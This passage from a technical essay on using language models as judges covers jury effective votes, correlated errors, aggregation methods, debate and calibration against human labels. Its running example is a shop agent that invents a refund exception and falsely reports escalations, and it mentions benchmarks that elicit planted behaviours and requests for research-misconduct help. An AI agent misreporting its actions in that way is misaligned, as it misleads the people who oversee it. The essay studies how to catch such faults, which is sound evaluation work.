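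In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) later ran 32 models on the same three tasks and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli got from nine. They also show that the count depends on what is measured. It would take between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people to reproduce the spread of human opinion as accurately as the 32 models did. A measure of how varied the models' deviations were gave 4.2 to 6.5.

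A panel with few effective votes can still outperform its best judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt had about 2.6 effective votes, yet together they outperformed each combination alone. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, a much wider gap than Kohli found, so mixing families helped more there.

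### What a jury is still good for

Kohli describes Verga and colleagues' 2024 case for juries as a comparison with the average judge, though their main comparison was with GPT-4. A jury usually does beat the average judge. In Kohli's own data, the nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the jury.

Kohli's data also support Verga and colleagues' point that with a jury, the developer doesn't have to guess which judge to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it scored 68.3% to the jury's 72.0%, and Qwen3-32B was the best judge. A jury protects against choosing a bad judge, though it sometimes does worse than a good judge would alone.

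Adding judges may also make results steadier. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) found that removing one of four judges changed 3.8% of outcomes, while replacing a lone judge with another changed 7.9%. As the paper acknowledges, removing a quarter of a jury is a smaller change than replacing the only judge, so the comparison favors the jury.

Picking jurors by individual accuracy alone makes a jury slightly less accurate than it could be. Li, Yu and Li checked every possible jury of five and of seven from their 32 models. They could always improve on the jury of the most accurate models by replacing one or two that duplicated the others, even with models that ranked 15th or lower individually. The gains were only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and finding the right swaps required labelled items.

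### Can a better way of counting votes help?

A majority vote counts every judge equally, regardless of what is known about them. The classic alternative is the *Dawid-Skene* method, from 1979, which doesn't need labels already known to be correct. It starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against that guess. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

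The method assumes that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. If most of a jury accepts false reports of escalations, the method treats those reports as true and marks down the one judge that objected. On MNLI, its accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap to the simulated jury. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy closed even less. Kohli concludes from these results that standard methods recover at most 11% of the loss. That figure excludes weighting judges based on their correlations, which closed about a fifth of the gap on a task with two answer choices but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

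Other researchers have built the dependence into the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets line up. Let J_j be 1 if judge j flags a transcript and 0 if it doesn't. The log-odds that the transcript contains a failure are then

b₀ + Σ a_j J_j + Σ b_jk J_j J_k,

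where the last sum covers every pair of judges. Each a_j is the weight of one judge's flag, and each b_jk adjusts the total when two judges both raise one. If judges 1 and 2 flag the same sound transcripts, b₁₂ can be negative, so that their joint objection counts for less than two separate ones. A simpler version assumes that judges depend on one another in the same way for failures and sound transcripts. The pair terms then cancel, leaving a weighted vote whose weights allow for the overlap.

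With six judges and no correct labels to learn from, the full model was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for weighted majority voting. It also beat voting on toxic comments (79% to 72%) and faulty summaries (68% to 61%). The paper also proves that dependence between judges can carry information. In one constructed case, each judge alone is no better than a coin toss, but the judges tend to agree on one class of items and not on the other. Voting gives no information about the class, while a rule based on how strongly the judges agree becomes almost perfect as the jury grows. The effective number of votes therefore limits what averaging can achieve, but some other rules can do better.

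Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, a method that first appeared at a workshop in 2025, look for the causes of shared error. They assume that scores reflect true quality plus a few hidden influences, such as a liking for long answers. From the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, Θ, they estimate two parts:

Θ = S − L.

S represents direct links between particular pairs of judges, and L represents the hidden factors that affect many judges at once. By default, the method treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. This choice will be wrong if length affects all the judges' scores more than quality does. The suggested safeguard is a small set of human ratings.

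CARE's headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority voting on a dataset called UltraFeedback. Compared with plain averaging, which did much better than majority voting there, the reduction is 9%. Acharya and colleagues also point out that UltraFeedback's reference scores came from GPT-4, so the improvement brought the jury closer to another model's scores rather than to people's. CARE still had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical scores and the highest accuracy on five of six classification and preference datasets. But it comes in two versions, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which to use. On one preference dataset, the first version scored 54% and the second 70%, while majority voting scored 63%.

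These gains don't contradict Kohli's 11%, because Kohli tested neither method. He argues that both methods face the same limit, and this must be true for some errors. When nine judges give the same wrong answer for the same reason, their votes look just like nine correct ones. The main results for the Ising model and CARE also leave out a comparison with the best single judge, where Kohli's jury did poorly. Li, Yu and Li have published the votes of their 32 judges, so somebody could run all these methods on the same data.

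### Do judges of trajectories share their errors?

Most of this evidence comes from short items with a fixed set of answers. No published study appears to give an effective number of votes for judges that read whole agent trajectories. Papers on agents usually report how often judges agree, as *iOSWorld* (2026) does for 128 runs by a phone agent and *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) does for 2,070 trajectories. Agreement doesn't measure the effective number of votes, because two perfect judges would agree on everything without sharing any errors.

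*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this. Four OpenAI models each named the first mistake in 57 runs by a coding agent. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra named the same step in 52 of them, while no other pair matched in more than 21. Because those two agreed so often, the four judges provided at most three independent opinions. The researchers also restarted the agent many times from points along its failed runs to find the step where its chance of success fell most. The two GPT-6 judges each named that step in only 3 of 47 failed runs, so their agreement was almost no evidence that they were right.

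Two other studies, on related material, also found judges making the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged the items, some of them dialogues, that a cheaper kind of judge had confidently got wrong. They repeated its errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that three judges of computer code all tended to accept more faulty work from more capable agents, so a jury of those three would have the same tendency.

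The correlation between judges on trajectories could be higher or lower than Kohli's 0.39. It could be higher because all the judges usually read the same transcript, so a tool result missing for one is missing for all. It could be lower because a long transcript gives each judge more places to overlook something, and different judges may overlook different things. Using that figure for trajectories would be a guess, especially since *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that even a single judge's error rates can change from one agent to another.

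A developer can measure the correlation by having people label a sample of transcripts and comparing the judges' errors. Kohli's estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 items. That would be too few for an agent that fails in 10% of conversations, because only 20 to 30 of the transcripts would contain a failure. The correlation can differ between transcripts with and without failures, as it did between labels on MNLI, where the effective votes ranged from 1.85 to 2.40. Until a developer has measured this, it is safer to assume that three judges provide fewer than two independent votes.

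### A rule in place of another judge

Adding judges doesn't help if none of them can see the evidence of a fault. Mohammadi's judge sees only the agent's reply, so nine copies of it would miss any fault that leaves the reply unchanged, just as one would. A single check of the tool log could find such faults.

A rule-based check can therefore add more than a second judge, even if it catches fewer failures by itself. For example, the judge that catches 70% of failures and passes 90% of sound conversations can be paired with a second check, so that a conversation fails if either one flags it. The rule in the last row catches only half of the failures, but its misses are unrelated to the judge's and it raises no false alarms.

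| Checks | Failures caught | Sound conversations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70% | 90% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 91% | 81% |
| Two judges, errors correlated at 0.391 | 83% | 85% |
| One judge and one rule | 85% | 90% |

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) tried something similar with real judges. Seven models decided whether 3,241 short programs were correct, and Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The effective number of votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. The whole gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split 4–3, since changing one vote can't reverse a 5–2 decision.

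The tests helped because they were more accurate than most of the judges and erred in the opposite direction. Running only some of the tests can let a faulty program through but never rejects a correct one, whereas the judges often rejected correct programs when the vote was close. This advantage is partly built in, because a program was defined as correct if it passed the full set of tests. Greater independence doesn't explain the benefit, since the tests' errors correlated with the judges' errors slightly more than the judges' errors did with one another.

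Shu's results also show that accuracy can fall when a good check is only one vote among seven. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and the best judge 87.2%, both well above any version of the jury. In the shop, three judges could outvote a rule that had correctly flagged an order lookup with no identity check before it. A reliable rule should be able to fail the conversation by itself, as the programmed checks can in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. The invented exception in turn 2 leaves nothing in the log for a rule to detect, so a second judge is more useful there.

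## What should be done when judges disagree?

Suppose two judges read turn 2 of the shop conversation, where the agent invented an exception to the refund rule, and one passes the turn while the other fails it. The right fix depends on why they disagree, and averaging the scores or adding a third judge wouldn't explain that. Five possible causes are worth checking.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
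| Random variation | Ask the same judge again with the same prompt | Take the majority of several readings |
| Unclear rubric | See whether disagreements cluster on particular clauses | Rewrite those clauses and compare the results with people's verdicts |
| Missing information | Show the judges the full logs and see whether they change their verdicts | Include the logs |
| No verdict | Count each judge's refusals and unreadable replies | Record missing data, then retry or use another judge |
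| No single right verdict | Give informed people the same evidence and ask them separately | Report the split |

### Random variation

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Most of the inconsistency came from 15 of the 29 questions, where the average was 23.6%, compared with 2.9% on the other 14.

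This affects how many readings a developer needs. If every question had the same 13.6% rate, the majority of three independent readings would match the judge's usual verdict about 95% of the time. In the experiment, reaching 95% took 11 readings because some questions were unstable, and even 15 readings brought those only to 90%. It therefore makes sense to ask about three times and continue only if the answers differ. Setting the models' temperature (the randomness of their output) to zero cut the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

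Both answers in each pair were good, so verdicts on clear failures should be steadier. Some of the changes in verdict may also reflect the order of the answers, which Yagubyan varied at random. More importantly, repeating a judgment only reveals the judge's usual verdict, and the study had no human labels to check whether that verdict was right.

A judge's scores also vary when it rates the same response repeatedly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a 2025 study, scored each response ten times, and at least 20% of the ratings differed from the judge's most common score. Yagubyan's repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale. If three jurors with the same underlying opinion varied that much, their highest and lowest scores would be more than 2 points apart about 5% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. ProofAgent Harness calls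 for a second vote at that gap, so noise alone would trigger some of its second votes.

### An unclear rubric

If each judge gives the same verdict every time but the judges still disagree with each other, they may be interpreting the rubric differently. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether disagreement can show which rubric clauses need repair. They split the rubrics of three benchmarks into 75 criteria, and five judges from three companies applied each one. For every criterion, they counted how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed criteria, adding examples where suitable ones existed. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria.

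On news summaries, rewriting the criteria the judges disagreed on raised their agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to about 0.65. Rewriting the control criteria instead left it at about 0.57, so choosing the disputed ones clearly mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and ordinary dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' standard for an effect.

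A rewrite can resolve an ambiguity with an interpretation that people don't share. The shop's judges may disagree about whether "we do sometimes make exceptions" counts as promising a refund. A new clause saying that only explicit promises count would make them agree, but it would be wrong if the shop's managers consider a hint just as serious. Whoever owns the policy should decide what the clause means before a model rewrites it.

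### One rule or the whole rulebook

A judge can also disagree with itself when the developer changes how many rules it checks at once. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a study from Princeton, called this *multi-rule inconsistency*. Let V(x, R) be 1 if a judge finds that response x breaks at least one rule in the set R, and 0 otherwise. The judge is inconsistent if, for some rule r in R,

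V(x, {r}) = 1 but V(x, R) = 0.

In one example, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without encouraging the parent to consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked that rule together with 56 others from OpenAI's Model Spec.

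When judges were inconsistent, they were almost always more lenient when they saw the larger set of rules. This inconsistency became more common in every model tested as the set grew. A jury may not reveal the problem, because jurors that all read the full rulebook can all become lenient. A better test is to give one judge the same rule alone and then in the full set.

The inconsistency doesn't show which verdict is right. Checking rules separately gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per rule and independent errors, 57 separate checks would wrongly flag 44% of sound responses. A judge that reads one rule alone may also miss an exception stated elsewhere. A long policy doesn't always make a judge lenient, since Im's GPT-5.6 Sol became far too strict when given one.

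Liao and colleagues found that training the judge and making the rules clearer both improved consistency, while prompts that imposed structured reasoning did not reliably help. A developer who can't train a judge could have it check each relevant rule separately, as Quan and colleagues do, and then review any violation alongside the related rules and exceptions. Developers can compare judges on this kind of task with MCJudgeBench (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that has judges mark each requirement as met, partly met or not met, and varies the prompt to see whether the verdicts change.

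### Missing evidence and missing verdicts

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) ran into both problems while testing whether models help with research misconduct. It gave 16 models 1,350 prompts, most of them requests for such help, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each model complied or refused.

Their limit of 400 tokens cut off some of the Gemini models' answers because the models had used much of it on reasoning. The researchers had Gemini begin with a label saying whether it was going to answer the request, and told the judges to rely mainly on the label when a response was extremely short. This can let a judge reach a verdict, but the verdict is then based on what the model said it would do. A judge that accepts the shop agent's report of an escalation is likewise relying on what the agent said rather than what it did. GPT-5 produced no visible answer under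 the limit, so the researchers allowed it more tokens. That is the better remedy because the judge can then see the answer itself.

Opus 4.7 returned no valid verdict on 979 of the 21,600 responses, or 4.5%, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.5. Opus's rate was higher for responses to the most covert requests for misconduct (7.0%) than for responses to the most overt (3.1%). The two judges agreed on 96.3% of the responses that both judged. If they had disagreed on all the others, agreement would have been 91.6%.

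A missing verdict shouldn't count as a score, as the false zeros in Acharya and colleagues' software showed. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, leaves unreadable replies out when combining votes. That is reasonable if the gaps are unrelated to what the transcripts contain. But if a judge mostly refuses to assess the worst conversations, leaving out its missing verdicts means that the fewest judges score those conversations, where their verdicts matter most. The developer should therefore retry or use another judge, and publish the number of missing verdicts for each kind of test.

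Missing verdicts can come from a fault outside the judge model. Han and Kim dropped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from their jury after it failed a format check. They later traced the failures to a batch-processing service that had not enforced the required format.

### When people disagree too

SciIntBench wrote each request for misconduct in four ways, from most overt to most covert, and added a benign version. In one scenario, a training run stopped at step 95 of 100. In the most overt prompt, the user asks whether the researcher can calculate the missing results from the trend and put them in the paper's table. In the covert prompt, the user asks how to write up the run without weakening the paper's story. Three people also labelled about 200 responses to each version. The fourth column of our table gives the average agreement between pairs of labellers, calculated from how often all three agreed.

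| Request | Two judges agree | Kappa between judges | Two people agree | GPT-5.5 agrees with most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 96.3% | 0.875 | 86% | 87.5% |
| Overt | 96.9% | 0.937 | 95% | 93.0% |
| Covert | 92.4% | 0.846 | 85% | 77.7% |
| Most covert | 96.7% | 0.919 | 96% | 96.5% |
| Benign | 99.0% | 0.820 | 99% | 99.0% |
| All | 96.3% | 0.942 | 92% | 90.8% |

The judges' kappa is 0.942 overall but 0.846 on covert requests. The overall figure is inflated, and higher than the kappa for any single kind of request, because mixing groups with very different refusal rates lowers the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is lowest on benign requests, despite 99% raw agreement, because wrongful refusals were rare.

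The judges' disagreements would also have been a poor way to find the difficult cases. The judges split on only 7.6% of covert requests, while the three people disagreed on 22.8% of their sample. On those requests, GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus far more often than with the majority of the three people.

People disagreed most on the most overt and covert prompts, which the researchers wrote by hand. A model rewrote these into the other two adversarial versions, which ask for something concrete, such as a finished table row. It is easier to tell whether a response supplies a table row than whether general advice amounts to help. Some disagreement that looks like a difference in values may therefore come from vague prompts, and a developer can reduce it by making the prompts more specific.

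When the request is clear and informed people still disagree, more than one verdict may be defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such rating tasks *indeterminate*. It compares *forced choice* ratings, where the reviewer picks one option, with *response set* ratings, where the reviewer picks every option they consider reasonable.

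Suppose 100 reviewers assess turn 2 of the shop conversation, and 60 choose "fail" when they have to pick one verdict. At least two situations could produce that result.

| Reviewers | Only "fail" is reasonable | Only "pass" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Forced to choose, pick "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Unsure | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 |

In the divided group, people hold opposing views of the policy, and somebody has to settle the disagreement. In the unsure group, everyone accepts "fail" and 80 people would also accept "pass". When those 80 have to choose one, half choose "pass" and half choose "fail". Forced choices can't distinguish the two groups.

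Guerdan and colleagues describe the relationship as

O = F(Eθ*).

Here θ* is the distribution of response sets that reviewers would give if they answered carefully, E describes their mistakes, and F describes how they pick one option when several seem reasonable. O is the distribution of forced choices the researcher sees. People and a judge can differ in F alone. If unsure people tend to choose "fail" and an unsure judge tends to choose "pass", they will appear to disagree even though both would accept either verdict.

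This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on a set of toxic comments, the judge selected using common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected using their own method. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examined tasks such as summarising computer code, found a related problem when researchers pool several people's labels into one. Judges then often appear to match or surpass people where the people themselves disagree.

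### What happens to a lone judge that is right

Suppose that in the earlier jury, which gave 9, 8 and 2, only the juror who gave the 2 noticed a missing identity check. The usual procedures differ widely in how they treat that juror.

| Procedure | Effect on the lone correct juror |
|---|---|
| Mean | It pulls the score down to 6.3, which may still be a pass |
| Median or majority vote | The other two outvote it |
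| Delphi round | It may convince the others or give way to them |
| Debate before a jury | An advocate can argue its side, but the jurors may still reject it |
| Tie-breaking judge | It gets no help, because 2–1 is not a tie |
| Referral to a person | Somebody can check its objection against the log |

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) used a Delphi round, as ProofAgent Harness does, to grade students' oral exams. Three models from different families scored each transcript. Each then read the other two models' scores, reasons and quotations, without learning which models had written them, and had to cite the transcript whether or not it changed its score. In one exam, a model lowered its score after another pointed out that the student had never worked through the project's second-order effects. Developers want revisions like this because anyone can check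 the evidence behind them.

Seeing only a number is more dangerous. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave judges a randomly drawn "earlier score" while they graded a revised answer. The scores therefore held no information about the answer, and the researchers concluded that such scores compromise a judge's independence. In a Delphi round, the developer could pass on only the reasons and quotations, without the scores.

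Even a well-designed discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, and discussion lets a lone judge overturn the other two in a share *u* of cases when it is right and *v* when it is wrong. Compared with a majority vote, accuracy changes by

3p(1 − p)²u − 3p²(1 − p)v.

Discussion therefore helps only if u/v is greater than p/(1 − p). If each judge is right 70% of the time, a lone dissenter who is right must be more than 2.3 times as likely to prevail as one who is wrong. At 90%, the dissenter must be more than nine times as likely, because a lone dissenter among good judges is usually wrong. These thresholds would change if the judges shared errors.

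### Does discussion make verdicts more accurate?

Most of the recent evidence on debate between judges is unfavourable. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the best debate between small models reached 87.04% accuracy, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge and 89.61% for the best majority vote. The debaters in that best debate were all copies of Qwen3-4B, which scored 87.81% on its own.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had judges decide after hearing a debate. Among models judging without special instructions, the debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, and it reduced accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 and the open models. Most ways of combining several judges brought no significant improvement, and neither did expanding panels from three judges to seven. The best method was a vote weighted by each judge's confidence. This weighting could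 help a lone correct judge, but only if that judge is also more confident than the others.

Discussion is much better at producing agreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate erases the disagreement that a later check would need, so a developer who sends only split verdicts to people would have little to send. The paper also describes a classifier, trained by another team, that decides when a minority should overturn the majority. Its reversals were right 81.2% of the time. Any method whose reversals are right more than half the time improves on the majority vote, so a cautious rule for trusting a minority may be more useful than open discussion.

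One exception is in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), where two models exchanged feedback once on questions about cultural norms, and a larger model then decided. The result beat the single debaters in 20 of 21 settings. The larger model doesn't explain all of the gain, since the debaters' own answers improved in 19 settings. The stronger model in each pair usually gained more from the exchange (in 14 settings).

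It can also be unclear where the gain from a tie-breaking or deciding judge comes from. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) had a strong model decide which arguments were best, with a majority vote as a fallback. This worked well for small debaters on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit shrank with stronger debaters and on legal and multi-step tasks. According to the paper, the gains for small models were expected because the deciding judge was strong. A developer with access to such a judge should first test how well it does alone.

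### A debate with advocates and a jury

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, give the sides of an argument to separate models, as in a courtroom. D3 compares two answers, and its quicker version works like this:

1. Three *advocates* for each answer make the strongest case they can for it.
2. A judge scores the two combined cases on criteria such as accuracy and relevance.
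3. *Jurors* with different personas read the whole debate and score both answers separately.
4. The majority of jurors decides, and the judge's score breaks a tie.

In the slower version, each answer has one advocate, and the two respond to each other and to the judge's feedback for several rounds. For the shop, one advocate could argue that the conversation should pass and another that it should fail. The second would then be looking for the missing identity check, even if most jurors would have overlooked it. The jurors vote separately, so they can't follow one another.

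With GPT-4 Turbo in every role, the quick version matched human judgments on 85.1% of comparisons from MT-Bench, and the slow version on 86.3%. A single judge matched them on 72.5%. The quick version used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the single judge, and the slow version about 5.5 times as many.

These results don't show that the debate itself helps. Adding jurors without personas raised accuracy from 72.5% to 81.3%, and personas added another 3.8 points. That comparison started with one juror without a persona, which had the same accuracy and kappa as the ordinary single judge. Either that juror read a debate and gained nothing from it, or it didn't read one and the comparison never tested the debate separately. The gain from five jurors running on one model is also surprisingly large next to the 0.06 points that Laddha and colleagues gained from a majority vote.

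### Referring a case to a person

A human reviewer can obtain missing logs and ask the policy's owner what a rule means, and a single correct objection can change the verdict, but human review is expensive. Suppose 10% of conversations are failures, and each of three judges catches 70% of failures and clears 90% of sound conversations. The table shows the results when people review only the conversations on which the judges disagree. The right-hand column uses the same model of correlated votes as before.

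| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sent to a person | 31% | 19% |
| Failures that all three judges pass | 3% | 12% |

When judges' errors are correlated, the judges disagree on fewer of the failures. Referring split decisions to people then takes less work but catches fewer failures, so people also need to read some of the conversations that the judges passed unanimously.

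The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the jury's scores, because the scores could influence a person as well as a model. The judges' quotations are safer to provide, since the reviewer can check them. If the judges disagree because a rule is unclear, the rubric should include the answer as a new example, or the same disagreement will come back in the next test.

### Keeping the split and still deciding

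A single pass-or-fail verdict discards information that a developer may need. Li's work supports keeping even weak judges' votes, because disagreement marks difficult items. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of paired answers, Li used labelled examples to turn the votes of 174 automatic judges into probabilities. The full panel averaged a log loss (a penalty for confident errors) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. The practical gain is small, since this means the right answer typically received a probability of 99.4% instead of 98.7%. Every item had a known right answer, so the result doesn't show how to handle cases with no clear right answer.

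Averages can also hide disagreement between judges. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) found that three judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. They also found that relevant knowledge increased agreement by 22% in education and 27% in academic work but reduced it in more subjective areas. They interpret the reduction as a genuine difference of view, in which case forcing those judges to agree would remove a real finding.

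However, the shop must either release its agent or hold it back, and a report full of unresolved splits lets its managers choose whichever reading they prefer. Guerdan and colleagues' method separates the record from the decision. If *y* is the share of raters who choose "fail", a conversation fails when

y ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the organisation sets as a matter of policy. If 40% of reviewers fail turn 2, the turn passes at a threshold of 50% and fails at 30%. The 40% stays in the record either way.

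The threshold can differ from rule to rule. The shop might hold back the agent if even one reviewer finds a privacy breach, but require a majority before failing it for an unhelpful tone. It should set these thresholds before anyone sees the results, since a manager who knows that 40% of reviewers failed the agent can set the threshold at 50% to get it released.

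## How is a judge checked against people, and its errors corrected?

A threshold helps only if the shop knows how much to trust the judge's verdicts. Suppose the shop holds back any agent that fails more than 10% of its test conversations, and the judge flags 12%. The agent's true failure rate may be below 10% if some flags are false alarms, or above 12% if the judge missed failures. To find out, someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels.

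### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for three procedures that solve different problems.

- **Matching people's scale.** If people usually give a 5 where the judge gives a 7, the developer converts one score to the other.
- **Matching frequencies.** The judge states probabilities. Of the conversations to which it gives an 80% chance of failure, about 80% should be failures.
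- **Correcting a rate.** The developer leaves the individual verdicts alone and adjusts the overall failure rate for the judge's known errors.

A judge can do well on one of these and still be useless. If an agent fails 10% of conversations and the judge gives every conversation a 10% chance of failure, its probabilities match the failure rate exactly, but it can't tell a good conversation from a bad one. Rescaling the scores doesn't fix a judge that ranks conversations in the wrong order. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a method described below, no adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order changes how many verdicts the method can safely automate.

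A persona prompt does none of the three. Telling a judge to act as a strict, well-calibrated auditor may lower its scores, but the prompt doesn't show how far those scores were from the ones people gave.

### Bloom's check against hand labels

Gupta and colleagues finished writing the prompt for Bloom's judge and then hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Eleven models scored the same transcripts. The researchers compared each model's scores with the human labels using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

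Correlation doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would keep almost the same correlation, but it would raise Bloom's elicitation rate, which counts scores of 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the low and high ends, which matter most for a threshold. The few large disagreements had no common pattern. Some involved transcripts full of jargon, and others borderline behaviour.

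The forty transcripts include only about three per behaviour, too few to show that the judge is reliable on any single behaviour. Even across all forty, sampling error alone means the correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The ranking of the judges also favours Claude models, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the prompt by studying those models' mistakes. Another model might have done better with a prompt refined on its own mistakes.

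When the same judges scored transcripts five times, the Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied a good deal, and varied more without extended reasoning. Consistent scores make results easier to repeat, but Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge was also consistent and missed nearly every forbidden write.

Because the researchers had planted odd habits in some models, they could also check Bloom without human labels. Bloom scored the altered models higher than the ordinary ones for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. This check tests the scenarios, the tester and the judge together, so a success doesn't show that the judge is accurate on subtle cases.

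### Why some papers report such high agreement

Several benchmarks from 2026 report much better judges than the earlier sections suggest. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores every turn of an agent's work as well as its result. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether phone agents can work out what a particular user wants. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into subgoals and has a judge check each one.

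| Study | What people labelled | Human labels | What the judge received | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 50 turns, with four scores each | Average of three experts | A rubric written for the task | 0.85 |
| Ning and colleagues | 100 trajectories | One person per trajectory | A rubric and the user's hidden preferences | 0.89 for criteria, 0.94 for tasks |
| Chong and colleagues | Eight sets of 27 to 42 subgoals | Success, failure or ambiguous | The subgoal to check | 0.60 to 0.94 |

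Much of the difference comes from the questions the judges were asked. One of Chong and colleagues' subgoals is that the agent should enable Wi-Fi. ClawTrack has about 39 rubric items per task. In a task about reconciling sales records, a planning turn earns the top mark for goal alignment only if the agent names the fields that link three files, all five categories for sorting the records, and the way to total the discrepancies. A judge with a rubric like that mostly has to check whether specific items are present. Im's judges had to decide whether a whole conversation was acceptable. On the related question of policy compliance, even the two human labellers reached a kappa of only about 0.31.

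The judges in these benchmarks also had something close to an answer key, which a team judging live conversations does not have. In iPrefBench, the judge is given the restaurant, time and party size the user had in mind, while the agent has to infer them or ask.

High agreement can also hide errors that people and the judge share. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't verify a database change that leaves no sign in the trajectory. A person reading the same trajectory can't either, so the two could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Gan and colleagues' results show how much a judge depends on the evidence in the trajectory. They measured the chance that a small judge scores a successful run above a failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. The untrained judge reached 0.90 on web tasks but only 0.53 on a set of coding tasks, where hidden software tests decided the outcome and never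 appeared in the trajectory.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Suppose a judge catches 97% of failures and clears 97% of sound conversations. If half of the conversations are failures, its kappa is 0.94, the same as Ning and colleagues' figure for whole tasks. If 5% are failures, its kappa is 0.75, and at 1% it is 0.38. The phone agents completed between 26% and 48% of their tasks, a mix of successes and failures that favours a high kappa. A shop's agent would hopefully fail much less often, so an equally accurate judge would have a lower kappa there.

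In a small sample, one or two verdicts can change kappa substantially. If 4 of 40 subgoals are failures and the judge misses one of them, with no false alarms, kappa is 0.84. If it misses two, kappa is 0.64. Most of the spread in Chong and colleagues' results could therefore come from a handful of verdicts. Their two lowest values, 0.60 and 0.71, came from an agent that ran on GPT-4.1, the same model as the judge. This may be a sign that the judge scored its own model's mistakes leniently, but sets of 40 and 37 subgoals are too small to tell.

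Chong and colleagues also counted the judge as agreeing with people on every subgoal that people marked ambiguous. In an invented example, people mark 5 of 40 subgoals ambiguous, and the judge passes 3 of those and fails 2. The judge disagrees with people on 4 of the other 35, passing 2 that people failed and failing 2 that people passed.

| Treatment of the 5 ambiguous subgoals | Kappa |
|---|---|
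| Leave them out | 0.68 |
| Count them as agreement | 0.73 |
| Make people choose, and they disagree with the judge on 2 | 0.60 |

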